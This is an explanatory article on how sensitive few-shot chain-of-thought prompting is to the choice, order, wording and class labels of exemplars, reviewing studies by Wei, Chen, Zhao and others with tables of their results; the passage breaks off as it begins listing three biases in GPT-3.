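# How sensitive few-shot chain-of-thought prompting is to the choice of exemplars and their class labels

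## What is a chain-of-thought exemplar, and what can vary in it?

A large language model takes in a passage of text, called the prompt, and produces words that are likely to follow it. A user can describe a task in the prompt and also include a few worked examples, called exemplars (many papers say "demonstrations" or "shots"). In few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, each exemplar contains a question, some written reasoning and an answer. The model continues this pattern, so it usually writes out some reasoning before it answers the new question. The technique dates from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Wang and colleagues.

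The exemplars are often only a few hundred words long, and a researcher may have written them in half an hour. The choice of exemplars can change how many questions the model gets right, even when the model, task and test questions stay the same. Researchers call this sensitivity to exemplars.

### One prompt in three forms

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification*, had language models sort sentences from medical papers into three classes: no advice, weak advice and strong advice. The prompts below use that task with invented sentences. The plainest version contains only the new question:

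> Sentence: Smokers in the trial reported more hearing loss than non-smokers.
>
> Does this sentence contain no advice, weak advice or strong advice?
>
> Answer:

This is a zero-shot prompt, because it contains no exemplar. A one-shot prompt puts one solved case in front of the same question:

> Sentence: Clinics should offer every patient over sixty a yearly hearing test.
>
> Does this sentence contain no advice, weak advice or strong advice?
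>
> Answer: strong advice.
>
> Sentence: Smokers in the trial reported more hearing loss than non-smokers.
>
> Does this sentence contain no advice, weak advice or strong advice?
>
> Answer:

The solved case about clinics is the exemplar, and "strong advice" is its class label, the category that the task assigns to that input. The exemplar goes straight from question to answer, so this is direct prompting, which the early papers call "standard prompting". The chain-of-thought (CoT) version keeps everything else and changes the exemplar's answer line:

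> Answer: "Should offer" is a recommendation, so the text gives advice. It has no hedge such as "may", so the advice is strong. The answer is strong advice.

The two sentences of reasoning are called the exemplar's rationale. "Rationale" also refers to the reasoning that the model writes for the new question. A prompt with several exemplars is called few-shot, and those exemplars, in their given order, are its exemplar set. Zero-shot CoT prompting uses an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" and no exemplars.

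### What the exemplars do to the model

Exemplars are text placed before the question, and they do not train the model in the usual sense. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these stay fixed while the model reads a prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3 and made few-shot prompting popular, defines the few-shot setting as one where the model receives a few demonstrations "as conditioning" and no weight updates are allowed.

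Let E be the exemplar set, x the new question and y a possible answer. Under direct prompting, the model assigns each answer a probability p(y | E, x), read as "the probability of y given E and x". For multiple-choice tasks, the GPT-3 researchers compared the probabilities of the listed options in roughly this way. Under CoT prompting, the model first writes a rationale r, with probability p(r | E, x), and then an answer, with probability p(y | E, x, r). The exemplars can therefore influence the answer both by affecting which rationale the model writes and by remaining in the prompt when the model moves from the rationale to the answer.

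Researchers call this in-context learning. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, warns that "learn" can mislead, because the model may already be able to do the task, in which case the exemplars only specify which task the user wants. Either way, a researcher can hold the model fixed, edit the exemplars and see how the answers change.

### What an experimenter can vary

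Schulhoff and colleagues list six design decisions for a few-shot prompt: the number of exemplars, their order, the distribution of their labels, the correctness of those labels, their format, and their similarity to the test question. A CoT prompt adds the rationale. For a classification task, the things that can vary are these:

- The questions. A researcher can draw exemplars at random from a dataset, write new ones, or look up, for every test question, the solved cases that most resemble it. The GPT-3 researchers made a fresh random draw for each test item. Many CoT studies use one fixed set for the whole test.
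- The class that each exemplar illustrates. A one-shot prompt for the health-advice task can illustrate one class and has to leave out the other two.
- The label balance, which is the share of the exemplars that belongs to each class. For tasks with two classes, *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) measures it by counting the positive exemplars in a set of four. For tasks with four or six classes the same paper counts how many different classes appear at all, which it calls label coverage.
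- The order. As *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) points out, k exemplars have k! possible orders. That makes 24 orders for four exemplars and 40,320 for eight.
- The number. The limit used to be the length of text that a model could take in. GPT-3 had room for 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), typically enough for 10 to 100 short exemplars without rationales. Chen and colleagues used one exemplar per class, so three for the health-advice task.
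- The wording of the rationale, including its length, the number of steps and the words in the input that it singles out. Five of the researchers on the health-advice study each wrote their own CoT prompts.
- The answer format. A prompt may list the options in a sentence, number them on separate lines or leave them out, and *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) compares these three layouts for the same question. Even the numbering can differ. In one of the health-advice templates "1" stands for weak advice, and in another it stands for strong advice.

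These features rarely change one at a time, which is the main difficulty in interpreting the evidence on exemplars. For example, a researcher might test whether an exemplar's class matters by replacing the "strong advice" exemplar about hearing tests with a "no advice" exemplar: "Hearing loss was more common in the group that took the drug." The table lists what this replacement changes.

| Feature | First exemplar | Replacement |
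|---|---|---|
| Class label | Strong advice | No advice |
| Kind of sentence | Recommendation to clinics | Report of a finding |
| Cue words | "should offer" | None |
| Steps in the rationale | Two: is there advice, and how strong is it? | One: is there advice? |
| Similarity to the test sentence about smokers | Shares a topic | Shares a topic and a form, since both compare two groups |

If the model's answers now differ, any of the five rows could be the reason, though the researcher wanted to test only the first. The rationale is especially awkward because a correct rationale for "no advice" stops before addressing strength, so the model has no pattern to follow for telling weak advice from strong.

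A researcher can change the order of the exemplars without changing their text. The other features are hard to separate, sometimes because of arithmetic. Four exemplars cannot cover three classes equally, so adding a fourth to a balanced set of three changes both the number of exemplars and the label balance. Changing the balance while keeping the number fixed means replacing one text with another.

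Researchers can partly work around this. They can keep the exemplar's sentence and change only its label, but then the label is wrong. They can edit the sentence as little as possible so that the class changes and the topic does not, for example by turning "should offer" into "may wish to offer". Or they can try many exemplars from each class and compare the averages, so that the peculiarities of single texts roughly cancel out. The last option takes the most computation, because the model has to answer the whole test again for every exemplar. Results from one exemplar set also may not carry over to another. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes work on selection methods which suggests that an exemplar's usefulness depends on the composition of the whole set as well as on its own quality.

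### Accuracy and macro-F1

To say that one exemplar set works better than another, a researcher needs a score. The simplest is accuracy:

accuracy = number of correct answers / number of items

Accuracy can overstate a model's ability when one class is much more common than the others. On a test with 90 items of a common class and 10 of a rare one, a model that always gives the common class scores 90%.

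Macro-F1 is a common remedy. The calculation starts with each class separately. For a given class, let TP (true positives) be the items of that class that the model labels correctly, FP (false positives) the items from other classes that the model puts into it, and FN (false negatives) the items of the class that the model puts elsewhere. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

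F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the items assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of the items belonging to a class that the model assigns to it. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, so a class with 10 items counts as much as a class with 90.

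For the model that always gives the common class, TP is 90, FP is 10 and FN is 0 on that class, and F1 is 180/190, or 0.947. On the rare class TP is 0 and FN is 10, so F1 is 0. The average is about 0.47. Compare a second model that gets 80 of the 90 common items right and 8 of the 10 rare ones:

| Model | Accuracy | F1, common class | F1, rare class | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the common class | 90% | 0.947 | 0 | 0.474 |
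| Gets 80 of 90 and 8 of 10 right | 88% | 0.930 | 0.571 | 0.751 |

The two scores rank the models in opposite orders. This matters for exemplars because a prompt that pushes a model towards the common class can raise its accuracy while making it nearly useless for finding the rare one. Parts of the health-advice data are about this lopsided. Of the 3,932 sentences from discussion sections, 3,635 contain no advice, so always answering "no advice" would be right 92% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.32.

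A handful of rare items can change macro-F1 considerably. If the second model gets one more rare item right, its macro-F1 rises by 0.027, about twice as much as for an additional common item. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the name is used for two formulas: the average of the per-class F1 scores, as above, and the F1 of the averaged precision and averaged recall. For the second model in the table, these give 0.75 and 0.77. Opitz and Burst show that the gap can reach 0.5 and that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently. Chen and colleagues use the first, as does `sklearn.metrics.f1_score` in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library.

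### Development sets and test sets

A researcher who can choose among many exemplar sets will naturally try several and keep the one that scores best. That score overestimates how well the set will do on new questions, because it partly reflects luck on the questions used to choose the set.

Suppose ten prompts all have a long-run accuracy of exactly 70%, and a researcher tests each of them on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would average about 77%, seven points above the true accuracy by chance alone. In practice all ten prompts are tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the gain is smaller, though still not zero.

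The standard protection is to compare prompts on a development set and then run the chosen prompt on a separate test set that played no part in the choice. In the example, the winning prompt's accuracy would fall back to about 70% on the test set. The GPT-3 researchers followed this procedure where they could, trying a few values for the number of exemplars on the development set and running the best value on the test set. Chen and colleagues put 20% of their data into the development set and 80% into the test set. They took their exemplars for direct prompting from the development set, which kept test questions and their answers out of the prompt.

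The protection lasts only as long as the test set doesn't influence the decisions. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, propose reserving the word "test" for data with no role in development, and they list repeated use of one test set as a common source of inflated scores. A researcher who looks at the test score, swaps an exemplar and runs the test again is using the test set as a second development set.

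Even with separate data, a comparison can depend on the choice of exemplars. If two models answer the same test with the same five exemplars, another set might narrow the gap between them or reverse it. Comparisons of prompting techniques have a similar problem when a new technique's inventors wrote its exemplars with care but took the baseline's from an older paper. Part of the reported gain may then come from the exemplars, and readers cannot tell how much from one score per technique.

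## How much did accuracy vary in the first chain-of-thought experiments?

When Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, researchers already knew that few-shot prompts could be fragile. In the most cited example, *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) found that reordering four exemplars in a direct prompt could change a GPT-3 model's accuracy on a sentiment task from 54.3% to 93.4%. Wei and colleagues therefore reran part of their evaluation with different rationales, exemplars and exemplar orders.

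They ran almost all of these tests on LaMDA 137B, a Google model with 137 billion weights, because queries to the larger models were limited and expensive. LaMDA was weak by later standards and solved only about one in seven problems on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, even with CoT prompting. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that, for much stronger models, exemplars mainly set the format of the output, so the numbers below are best read as a record of how older models behaved.

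### What the researchers changed

The researchers wrote the eight exemplars in the basic math prompt and did not tune them. One author, "Annotator A", wrote the rationales. Two co-authors, B and C, then independently wrote rationales for the same eight questions, and Annotator A also wrote a second, more concise set.

The differences between the annotators' chains of thought are small to a human reader. One exemplar asks how many computers are in a server room that starts with nine and gains five a day from Monday to Thursday. Annotator A writes "For each of 4 days" directly, while Annotator C first explains that Monday to Thursday is four days. The terse version is little more than two equations. All the writers knew what CoT prompting was for, so the test covers less variety than ordinary users would produce.

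Wei and colleagues also drew three new exemplar sets at random from the GSM8K training data, which comes with worked solutions. These sets changed both the questions and the rationales. The researchers drew only from problems of at most 60 tokens and two steps, so that the exemplars would fit into the prompt and be about as simple as the handwritten ones.

They ran every variant in five random orders and reported the mean and standard deviation. LaMDA always picked the most likely next token, so the standard deviation reflects the order of the exemplars and not random sampling. The table shows four of the nine tasks. MAWPS is another collection of math word problems. In sports understanding, the model has to say whether a sentence is plausible, such as one about a soccer player catching a pass in American football. In the coin-flip task, it has to say whether a coin is still heads up after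 two people have each flipped it or left it alone.

| Prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS | Sports (yes/no) | Coin flip (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 6.5 ± 0.4 | 43.2 ± 0.9 | 59.5 ± 3.0 | 49.0 ± 2.1 |
| CoT, annotator A | 14.3 ± 0.4 | 57.9 ± 1.5 | 85.8 ± 1.8 | 99.6 ± 0.3 |
| CoT, annotator B | 15.5 ± 0.6 | 58.2 ± 1.0 | 75.4 ± 2.7 | 77.5 ± 7.9 |
| CoT, annotator C | 17.6 ± 1.0 | 60.1 ± 2.0 | 81.1 ± 3.6 | 71.4 ± 11.1 |
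| CoT, concise style | 11.1 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.7 | not tested | not tested |
| CoT, GSM8K set α | 12.6 ± 0.6 | 53.9 ± 1.1 | not tested | not tested |
| CoT, GSM8K set β | 12.7 ± 0.5 | 60.9 ± 0.8 | not tested | not tested |
| CoT, GSM8K set γ | 12.6 ± 0.7 | 54.2 ± 4.7 | not tested | not tested |

*Mean accuracy in percent over five exemplar orders, with the standard deviation.*

A final experiment varied the number of exemplars on five datasets where direct prompting had barely improved with model size. CoT prompting still outperformed direct prompting. Eight exemplars with rationales filled LaMDA's 1,024-token input, so the experiment could not test more.

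### The gain survived, but its size changed

On all nine tasks, every CoT variant had a higher average accuracy than direct prompting. Wei and colleagues concluded that CoT prompting doesn't depend on a particular linguistic style, and the evidence supports that conclusion for these tasks.

On GSM8K, the gain over direct prompting ranged from 4.6 percentage points with the concise rationales to 11.1 with annotator C's, or from about 60 to about 146 more correct answers on the 1,319 test problems. The spread from reordering the exemplars was at most one point on this task, so their order can't account for the difference.

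No set of rationales was best on every task. The concise rationales came last on GSM8K but first on SVAMP, another set of math problems, with 38.7% against 36.7% for annotator A's. Annotator C's rationales scored highest on GSM8K but lowest on coin flips and on a task that asks for the last letters of the words in a name (68.1% against 77.5% for A's). The three sets drawn from GSM8K scored within 0.1 points of each other on GSM8K but differed by up to seven points on MAWPS.

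The robustness tests also leave out some tasks where CoT prompting did little for LaMDA. On AQuA, which has multiple-choice algebra problems, CoT prompting lowered LaMDA's accuracy from 25.5% to 20.6%. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require several facts, it raised accuracy by only three points, from 62.4% to 65.4%. Scores on sports understanding differed by as much as ten points depending on which annotator wrote the rationales, so a different writer's rationales might well have erased or tripled the StrategyQA gain.

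Wei and colleagues say in their appendix that prompt engineering still matters. On one task they tried early on, reversing a list of five items, two co-authors could not write rationales that got the model to solve it, but a third wrote some that got it to solve the task perfectly.

### The coin-flip result

Accuracy varied most on coin flips. The model scored 99.6% with annotator A's rationales, 77.5% with B's and 71.4% with C's. All three prompts used the same questions and class labels, and only the reasoning differed. The 28.2-point gap between A and C became a standard example of the sensitivity of CoT prompting, cited for instance in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

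Exemplar order also mattered far more here than on the other tasks, but only for B and C, whose standard deviations were 7.9 and 11.1 points, compared with 0.3 for A. Wei and colleagues suggest that a run of exemplars from one category probably biased the model's answers, the kind of effect Zhao and colleagues had described for direct prompting.

The published prompt has eight exemplars, four with the answer "yes" and four with "no", and the appendix prints them in the order yes, yes, no, no, no, no, yes, yes. Four of each can be arranged in 70 label patterns, and in 36 of these at least three exemplars in a row have the same answer. So about half of all random shuffles contain such a run, and five shuffles will usually include some that have one and some that don't.

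That makes the explanation plausible but incomplete. Annotator A's exemplars had the same labels, and their order made almost no difference. If runs of one label bias the model's answers, the strength of that bias must depend on the rationales. A's rationales all name the people who flipped the coin, count the flips, say whether the number is odd or even, and then give the answer. Perhaps B's or C's left more of this reasoning to the final step. The appendix prints B's and C's rationales only for the math problems, so readers can't check there.

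Two other results in the same tables count against a simple label-based explanation. Sports understanding is also a yes/no task, and its prompt has four exemplars of each class, yet exemplar order affected its accuracy about as much under CoT prompting as under direct prompting. The largest order effect outside the coin-flip task, a standard deviation of 4.7 points, came from set γ on MAWPS, where the answers are numbers and there are no classes to form a run.

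With direct prompting on coin flips, the model was guessing, so the low standard deviation of 2.1 points is weak evidence of stability. On a test with about as many "yes" as "no" answers, a model that always says "yes" scores about 50%, and so does one that always says "no". Reordering the exemplars could therefore have switched the model from one answer to the other without changing its accuracy. Annotator A's result of 99.6% leaves little room for the effect of a bad order to show.

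The scores for the five orders of C's rationales had a mean of 71.4 and a standard deviation of 11.1, so none can have been below about 49, the average for direct prompting. A user with an unlucky order might still have gained almost nothing over direct prompting.

### How small is a small standard deviation?

Outside the coin-flip task, most of the standard deviations are around two points or less. Zhang and colleagues say that changing the order makes a difference of less than 2% in most tasks, which understates the effect because the gap between the best and worst orders is larger than the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five orders will typically beat the worst by four to five points.

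*Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) gives the extremes directly, for 16 random orders of the same exemplars and a stronger model than LaMDA:

| Task | Type of answer | Worst order | Average | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Number | 58.0% | 61.5% | 64.6% |
| StrategyQA | Yes or no | 70.5% | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| E-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | One of three classes | 68.7% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

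The gap in accuracy between the worst and best exemplar orders was 6.6 points for the math problems, 6.3 for the yes/no questions and 7.5 for the three-class task. Order mattered about equally whether or not the answers were class labels. In the same study, rewriting the explanations had a larger effect than reordering them. Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, also found that shuffling the exemplars changed GPT-3's accuracy on math problems.

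Because LaMDA's results varied little between exemplar orders, Wei and colleagues saved computation by running every other model with a single order. No plausible reordering would undo the main result, in which PaLM 540B, Google's largest model in the study, went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. But PaLM gained only 1.8 points on both CommonsenseQA (78.1% to 79.9%) and ASDiv, another set of math problems (72.1% to 73.9%), and a few points of spread between orders could account for gains that small.

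### Label balance stayed fixed

These experiments varied the rationales, questions, order and number of exemplars, but never the label balance by itself. The published prompts for coin flips and sports understanding both have four "yes" and four "no" exemplars, and the StrategyQA prompt has three of each. So the results cannot show what would have happened with six "yes" and two "no", or with exemplars from only one class.

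A prompt with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" exemplars can still be unbalanced within a label. The coin ends up heads if both people flip it or if neither does, but three of the four "yes" exemplars show two flips and only one shows none. In one of the errors that Wei and colleagues print, neither person flips the coin, but the model writes that the first person did and reasons correctly from there to "no". A single error is weak evidence, but this one occurs in the case that the prompt covers least.

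A direct test of the labels' effect would keep one annotator's style, vary the shares of "yes" and "no" exemplars in the prompt, and score "yes" and "no" questions separately. The published tables give only overall accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether the model did badly with C's rationales because it got the "yes" questions wrong, the "no" questions, or both.

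## What happens when a single exemplar shows a different class?

In early 2023, Chen and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model one exemplar with a rationale, then changed the class that the exemplar illustrated and scored the model again on the same sentences. Macro-F1 changed by 0.09 to 0.17, depending on the dataset. These numbers are tentative because some of the preprint's tables contradict each other and each class probably had only one exemplar.

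### The tasks and the prompts

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how well language models could process clinical text. They could not send patient records to OpenAI's servers, so they used sentences from published medical research. The health-advice sentences form three datasets: one from discussion sections, one from structured abstracts (those divided under headings such as "Methods") and one from unstructured abstracts. The classes are much more lopsided in some datasets than in others:

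| Class | Discussion sections | Unstructured abstracts | Structured abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3,635 | 890 | 3,575 |
| Weak advice | 162 | 28 | 1,482 |
| Strong advice | 135 | 16 | 925 |

The other task is to classify 3,061 conclusion sentences from abstracts by the kind of relationship they state. The four classes are no relationship, correlation ("associated with"), direct causal effect ("can be improved by") and conditional causal effect, which is a causal claim with a hedge ("may reduce the risk").

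Each CoT exemplar contains a sentence, a question that lists the classes, the instruction "Let's think step by step", a rationale of two to four short steps, and the answer. In one exemplar, the sentence is that Georgian public health specialists working on HIV should prioritize certain interventions. The rationale is that the sentence makes an actionable suggestion and the word "should" makes the suggestion strong, so this is strong advice.

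The researchers averaged macro-F1 over four parts of the test set, which held 80% of the sentences. They used two GPT-3.5 models, Davinci-003 and Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Because of the cost, they tested GPT-4 only with zero-shot and few-shot CoT prompts, so the one-shot results don't cover it.

### Scores by class of the exemplar

These are the test scores for the health-advice task when the prompt contained one CoT exemplar:

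| Class of the exemplar | Discussion sections | Unstructured abstracts | Structured abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.421 | 0.410 | 0.552 |
| Weak advice | 0.430 | 0.283 | 0.381 |
| Strong advice | 0.343 | 0.319 | 0.447 |

*Macro-F1 on the test set.*

And these are the scores for causal claims:

| Class of the exemplar | Sentences of this class in the data | Macro-F1 on the test set |
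|---|---|---|
| No relationship | 1,356 | 0.526 |
| Correlational | 998 | 0.455 |
| Conditional causal | 213 | 0.553 |
| Direct causal | 494 | 0.386 |

An exemplar from the most common class did best on two datasets and came within 0.03 of the best on the other two. The rarer classes had no consistent ranking. A "weak advice" exemplar gave the highest score on discussion sections and the lowest on both kinds of abstract. On the causal task, an exemplar from the rarest class, conditional causal, gave the highest score.

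The structured abstracts provide the best evidence. Their test set has about 4,800 sentences, including roughly 1,200 with weak advice and 740 with strong advice, so a gap of 0.17 is very unlikely to be due to chance in which sentences were included. The unstructured abstracts provide much weaker evidence, because their test set has only about 22 sentences with weak advice and 13 with strong advice.

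It is unclear which model produced these numbers. Chen and colleagues label the breakdown by class as Davinci's results, but in another table they list the highest score from each dataset (0.430, 0.410, 0.552 and 0.553) as Turbo's. That table gives Davinci 0.418, 0.423, 0.470 and 0.489, none of which appears in the breakdown. If the second table is right, the breakdown describes Turbo.

### One exemplar compared with one per class

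The researchers also ran few-shot CoT prompts with one exemplar per class, three for health advice and four for causal claims. The size of the improvement depends on which of the two models produced the one-shot scores, so the table gives the improvement for each.

| Prompt | Discussion sections | Unstructured abstracts | Structured abstracts | Causal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single CoT exemplar | 0.430 | 0.410 | 0.552 | 0.553 |
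| One CoT exemplar per class, Turbo | 0.603 | 0.670 | 0.699 | 0.566 |
| One CoT exemplar per class, Davinci | 0.671 | 0.617 | 0.718 | 0.649 |
| No exemplar, direct prompting, Turbo | 0.506 | 0.489 | 0.484 | 0.288 |
| No exemplar, direct prompting, Davinci | 0.503 | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.242 |

*Macro-F1 on the test set.*

On health advice, the full set of exemplars beat the best single exemplar by at least 0.14, whichever model is used for the comparison. On causal claims, the full set of four beat the best single exemplar by about 0.10 if the one-shot scores are Davinci's, but by only 0.01 if they are Turbo's.

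A single CoT exemplar could also be worse than none. On discussion sections and unstructured abstracts, both models scored lower with each of the three exemplars than with direct prompting and no exemplar. On causal claims, even the worst exemplar scored about 0.10 higher than direct prompting.

Going from one exemplar to one per class changes both the number of exemplars and the share of classes that the prompt covers. Three exemplars of the same class would have changed only the number, but the study has no such prompt. Covering every class doesn't seem to be enough to improve results, because without rationales, going from one exemplar to one per class lowered the health-advice scores on all three datasets for both models. On discussion sections, Turbo fell from 0.513 to 0.475. Perhaps the model needed the rationales to see what separates the classes. But the preprint doesn't show whether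 the prompts with and without rationales used the same exemplar sentences, so other differences may have played a part.

### Some prompts did worse than a constant answer

Chen and colleagues compared their scores with random guessing, which gets 0.174 on unstructured abstracts. By that measure, even the worst one-shot CoT prompt had learned something. But a program that ignores the sentence and always answers "no advice" does much better than random guessing. Using the class counts above, its F1 for "no advice" on unstructured abstracts is

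2 × 890 / (2 × 890 + 28 + 16) = 1,780 / 1,824 = 0.976

and its F1 for the two other classes is 0. The average over the three classes is 0.325. The same calculation gives the 0.320 mentioned earlier for discussion sections, and 0.249 on structured abstracts.

On unstructured abstracts, the model scored 0.283 with a "weak advice" exemplar and 0.319 with a "strong advice" exemplar, both below the 0.325 scored by always giving the same answer. On discussion sections, the model with the "strong advice" exemplar beat the constant answer by only 0.02.

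A model can score below the constant answer and still find some advice. Suppose it correctly labels half of the rare sentences (14 weak and 8 strong) and labels the rest "no advice". If it also mislabels 400 of the 890 no-advice sentences, 200 as weak and 200 as strong, its macro-F1 is about 0.295. Such a model would be useless for automatic sorting but might still help someone who wants a shortlist to check by hand.

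The published results don't break the one-shot scores down by class, so readers can't tell whether this happened. The errors that Chen and colleagues print for GPT-4 make it plausible that it did, even though GPT-4 had an exemplar of every class. In seven of the nine printed errors on unstructured abstracts, the model found advice in a sentence that had none. For instance, it assigned the label "strong advice" to a remark that future research should look at some topic.

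### Development scores and test scores

According to the paper's methods section, the researchers compared prompts on the development set and ran the best one on the test set. But each one-shot CoT score in the main results table is the dataset's highest test score, whichever class of exemplar produced it. The table below shows the scores that selecting on the development set would have given.

| Dataset | Best exemplar on the development set | Development score | Test score of that exemplar | Score in the main results |
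|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion sections | No advice | 0.411 | 0.421 | 0.430 |
| Unstructured abstracts | Strong advice | 0.430 | 0.319 | 0.410 |
| Structured abstracts | No advice | 0.423 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Causal claims | Conditional causal | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.553 |

The average over the four datasets would fall from 0.486 to 0.461, and nearly all of the difference comes from the unstructured abstracts.

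That dataset was too small for the development set to identify the best prompt. The development set was 20% of 934 sentences, or about 187, and only about three of those contain strong advice. If a model labels three sentences as strong advice, its F1 for that class is 0.33 if one is right and 0.67 if two are, which changes macro-F1 by 0.11. The drop from 0.430 to 0.319 is the same size, so a single sentence could account for it.

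A figure caption gives yet another rule, that the one-shot prompts used an exemplar from the most common class. Under that rule, the reported scores should have been 0.421, 0.410, 0.552 and 0.526. Two of these four differ slightly from the main results.

The development scores may be wrong. For causal claims, three of the four match the test scores to three decimal places (0.526, 0.455 and 0.553), and only the score for the direct causal exemplar differs, at 0.456 against 0.386. Two of the health-advice scores are also the same in both tables. Scores from about 610 and 2,450 different sentences would rarely agree this closely, so someone probably copied numbers from one table into the other. This makes the causal results by class less certain.

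None of this affects the study's main results, which come from few-shot CoT prompts. *Evaluating the ChatGPT family of models for biomedical reasoning and classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), the version published in a medical informatics journal, gives the same figures in its abstract, 0.671 to 0.770 for health advice and 0.682 for causal claims. The researchers released their code, prompts and model outputs, so a recount could show which one-shot table is right.

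### Class or wording?

Even if every number is correct, the study can't separate the effect of an exemplar's class from the effect of its wording. The appendix prints one CoT exemplar per class for each dataset, and the one-shot prompts most likely used those same texts, so the sentence, the rationale and the label all changed together. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to the exemplars' text and compare them to the way irrelevant context can distract a model from arithmetic problems.

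Some of the exemplars differ in ways besides class that could easily affect their scores. The "weak advice" exemplar for discussion sections describes a drug that "could potentially be used" to prevent cancer from coming back. Its rationale goes from the suggestion to the hedge to the conclusion that the advice is weak. The "weak advice" exemplar for unstructured abstracts describes a treatment that "may not be indicated" in routine heart surgery, which is a hedged recommendation against the treatment. Its rationale treats "may not" as a sign of a weak opinion but doesn't mention that the advice is to avoid the treatment. This exemplar had the lowest score in the table, but the reason could be its unusual sentence rather than its class.

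The direct causal exemplar has a similar problem. It uses a sentence about how patients' nutrition "can be improved" by early supplements, and in its rationale "can" counts as a sign of strong certainty, though many readers would take it as a mild hedge. A model that applied this rule to other sentences might confuse direct with conditional claims, which could help explain the low score of 0.386.

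GPT-4 can follow the wording of its exemplars closely when it writes rationales. In the few-shot prompt for unstructured abstracts, the "strong advice" exemplar includes the step "'Should be' indicates a strong opinion." GPT-4 wrote the same sentence when it wrongly classified a remark about future research as strong advice. A one-shot prompt with only that exemplar would contain the rule but no example of a no-advice sentence to counter it.

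Averaging over several exemplars per class would separate the effect of class from the effect of wording, but this takes a lot of time when people have to write the rationales. Chen and colleagues estimate that each few-shot CoT prompt took about half an hour to write. They also spent $1,299 on OpenAI's models in February and March 2023.

### Later studies with several exemplars per class

Two studies from November 2026 tested more than one exemplar per class, though neither included rationales. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, evaluated five small open models on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They drew ten random exemplars for each class, used one exemplar per prompt, and compared the classes across the ten draws.

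An "entailment" exemplar, in which the second sentence follows from the first, gave the best average one-shot score in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. However, the exemplar's class had a statistically significant effect in only three of the ten comparisons on the two datasets with two classes. On MNLI, which has three classes, the effect was significant for four of the five models. The exception, Mistral 7B, showed no significant effect on any dataset.

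The effect was very consistent where it was strong. For Llama 3.1 8B on one of the two-class datasets, Dikaios and colleagues report an effect size of 0.89, the largest their test can produce with ten draws, which means the entailment exemplar did better in all ten. So an exemplar's class can matter by itself, at least for some small models under direct prompting.

Of the models tested, Llama 3.2 3B's answers departed furthest from the true mix of classes. On MNLI with no exemplar, about 26% of its answers would have had to change class to match that mix. The figure was 28% with an entailment exemplar and 61% with a neutral one. The maximum is 67%, for a model that always gives the same answer, so with one neutral exemplar Llama gave the same answer almost every time.

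The other study, *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. The prompt contained one exemplar with a verdict of "Yes" or "No". The share of answers the judge accepted was 5.1 percentage points higher with "Yes" exemplars than with "No" exemplars on one benchmark, and 7.4 points higher on another.

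Ahmad and colleagues used only two exemplars for each verdict, and results differed a lot between the two. On the second benchmark, the judge accepted 77.0% of answers with one "No" exemplar and 65.0% with the other, a 12-point gap that is larger than the average difference between "Yes" and "No". On the first benchmark, one "Yes" exemplar scored slightly below the higher-scoring "No" exemplar. The model that wrote the answers also saw the exemplar, so part of the change may have come from the answers rather than the judge. With one exemplar per verdict, as in the health-advice study, a researcher could have found a large effect of class, no effect, or a reversed one, depending on which exemplars they picked.

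Showing one exemplar of each class doesn't guarantee neutral answers either. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether models could recognize light-verb constructions, phrases such as "take a walk" in which the noun carries most of the meaning. The prompt included one positive and one negative example for each verb, without rationales. Llama 3.1 8B tended to give the positive label too often, while Qwen 2.5 did well on the negative cases but missed many of the positive ones.

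## Why do exemplar labels pull a model's answers, and does written reasoning stop it?

Researchers understand the effect of exemplar labels best under direct prompting, where anyone with access to the model's label probabilities can measure how much each one changes with different exemplars. There is much less evidence about cases where the model writes a rationale first.

### Three biases in GPT-3

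Zhao and colleagues found that reordering four exemplars moved the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model between 54.3% and 93.4% on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences to be labeled positive or negative. Reordering just two exemplars, one positive and one negative, had a similar effect. The model scored 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3%, about chance, with the positive review first.

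Zhao and colleagues attributed the instability to three biases:

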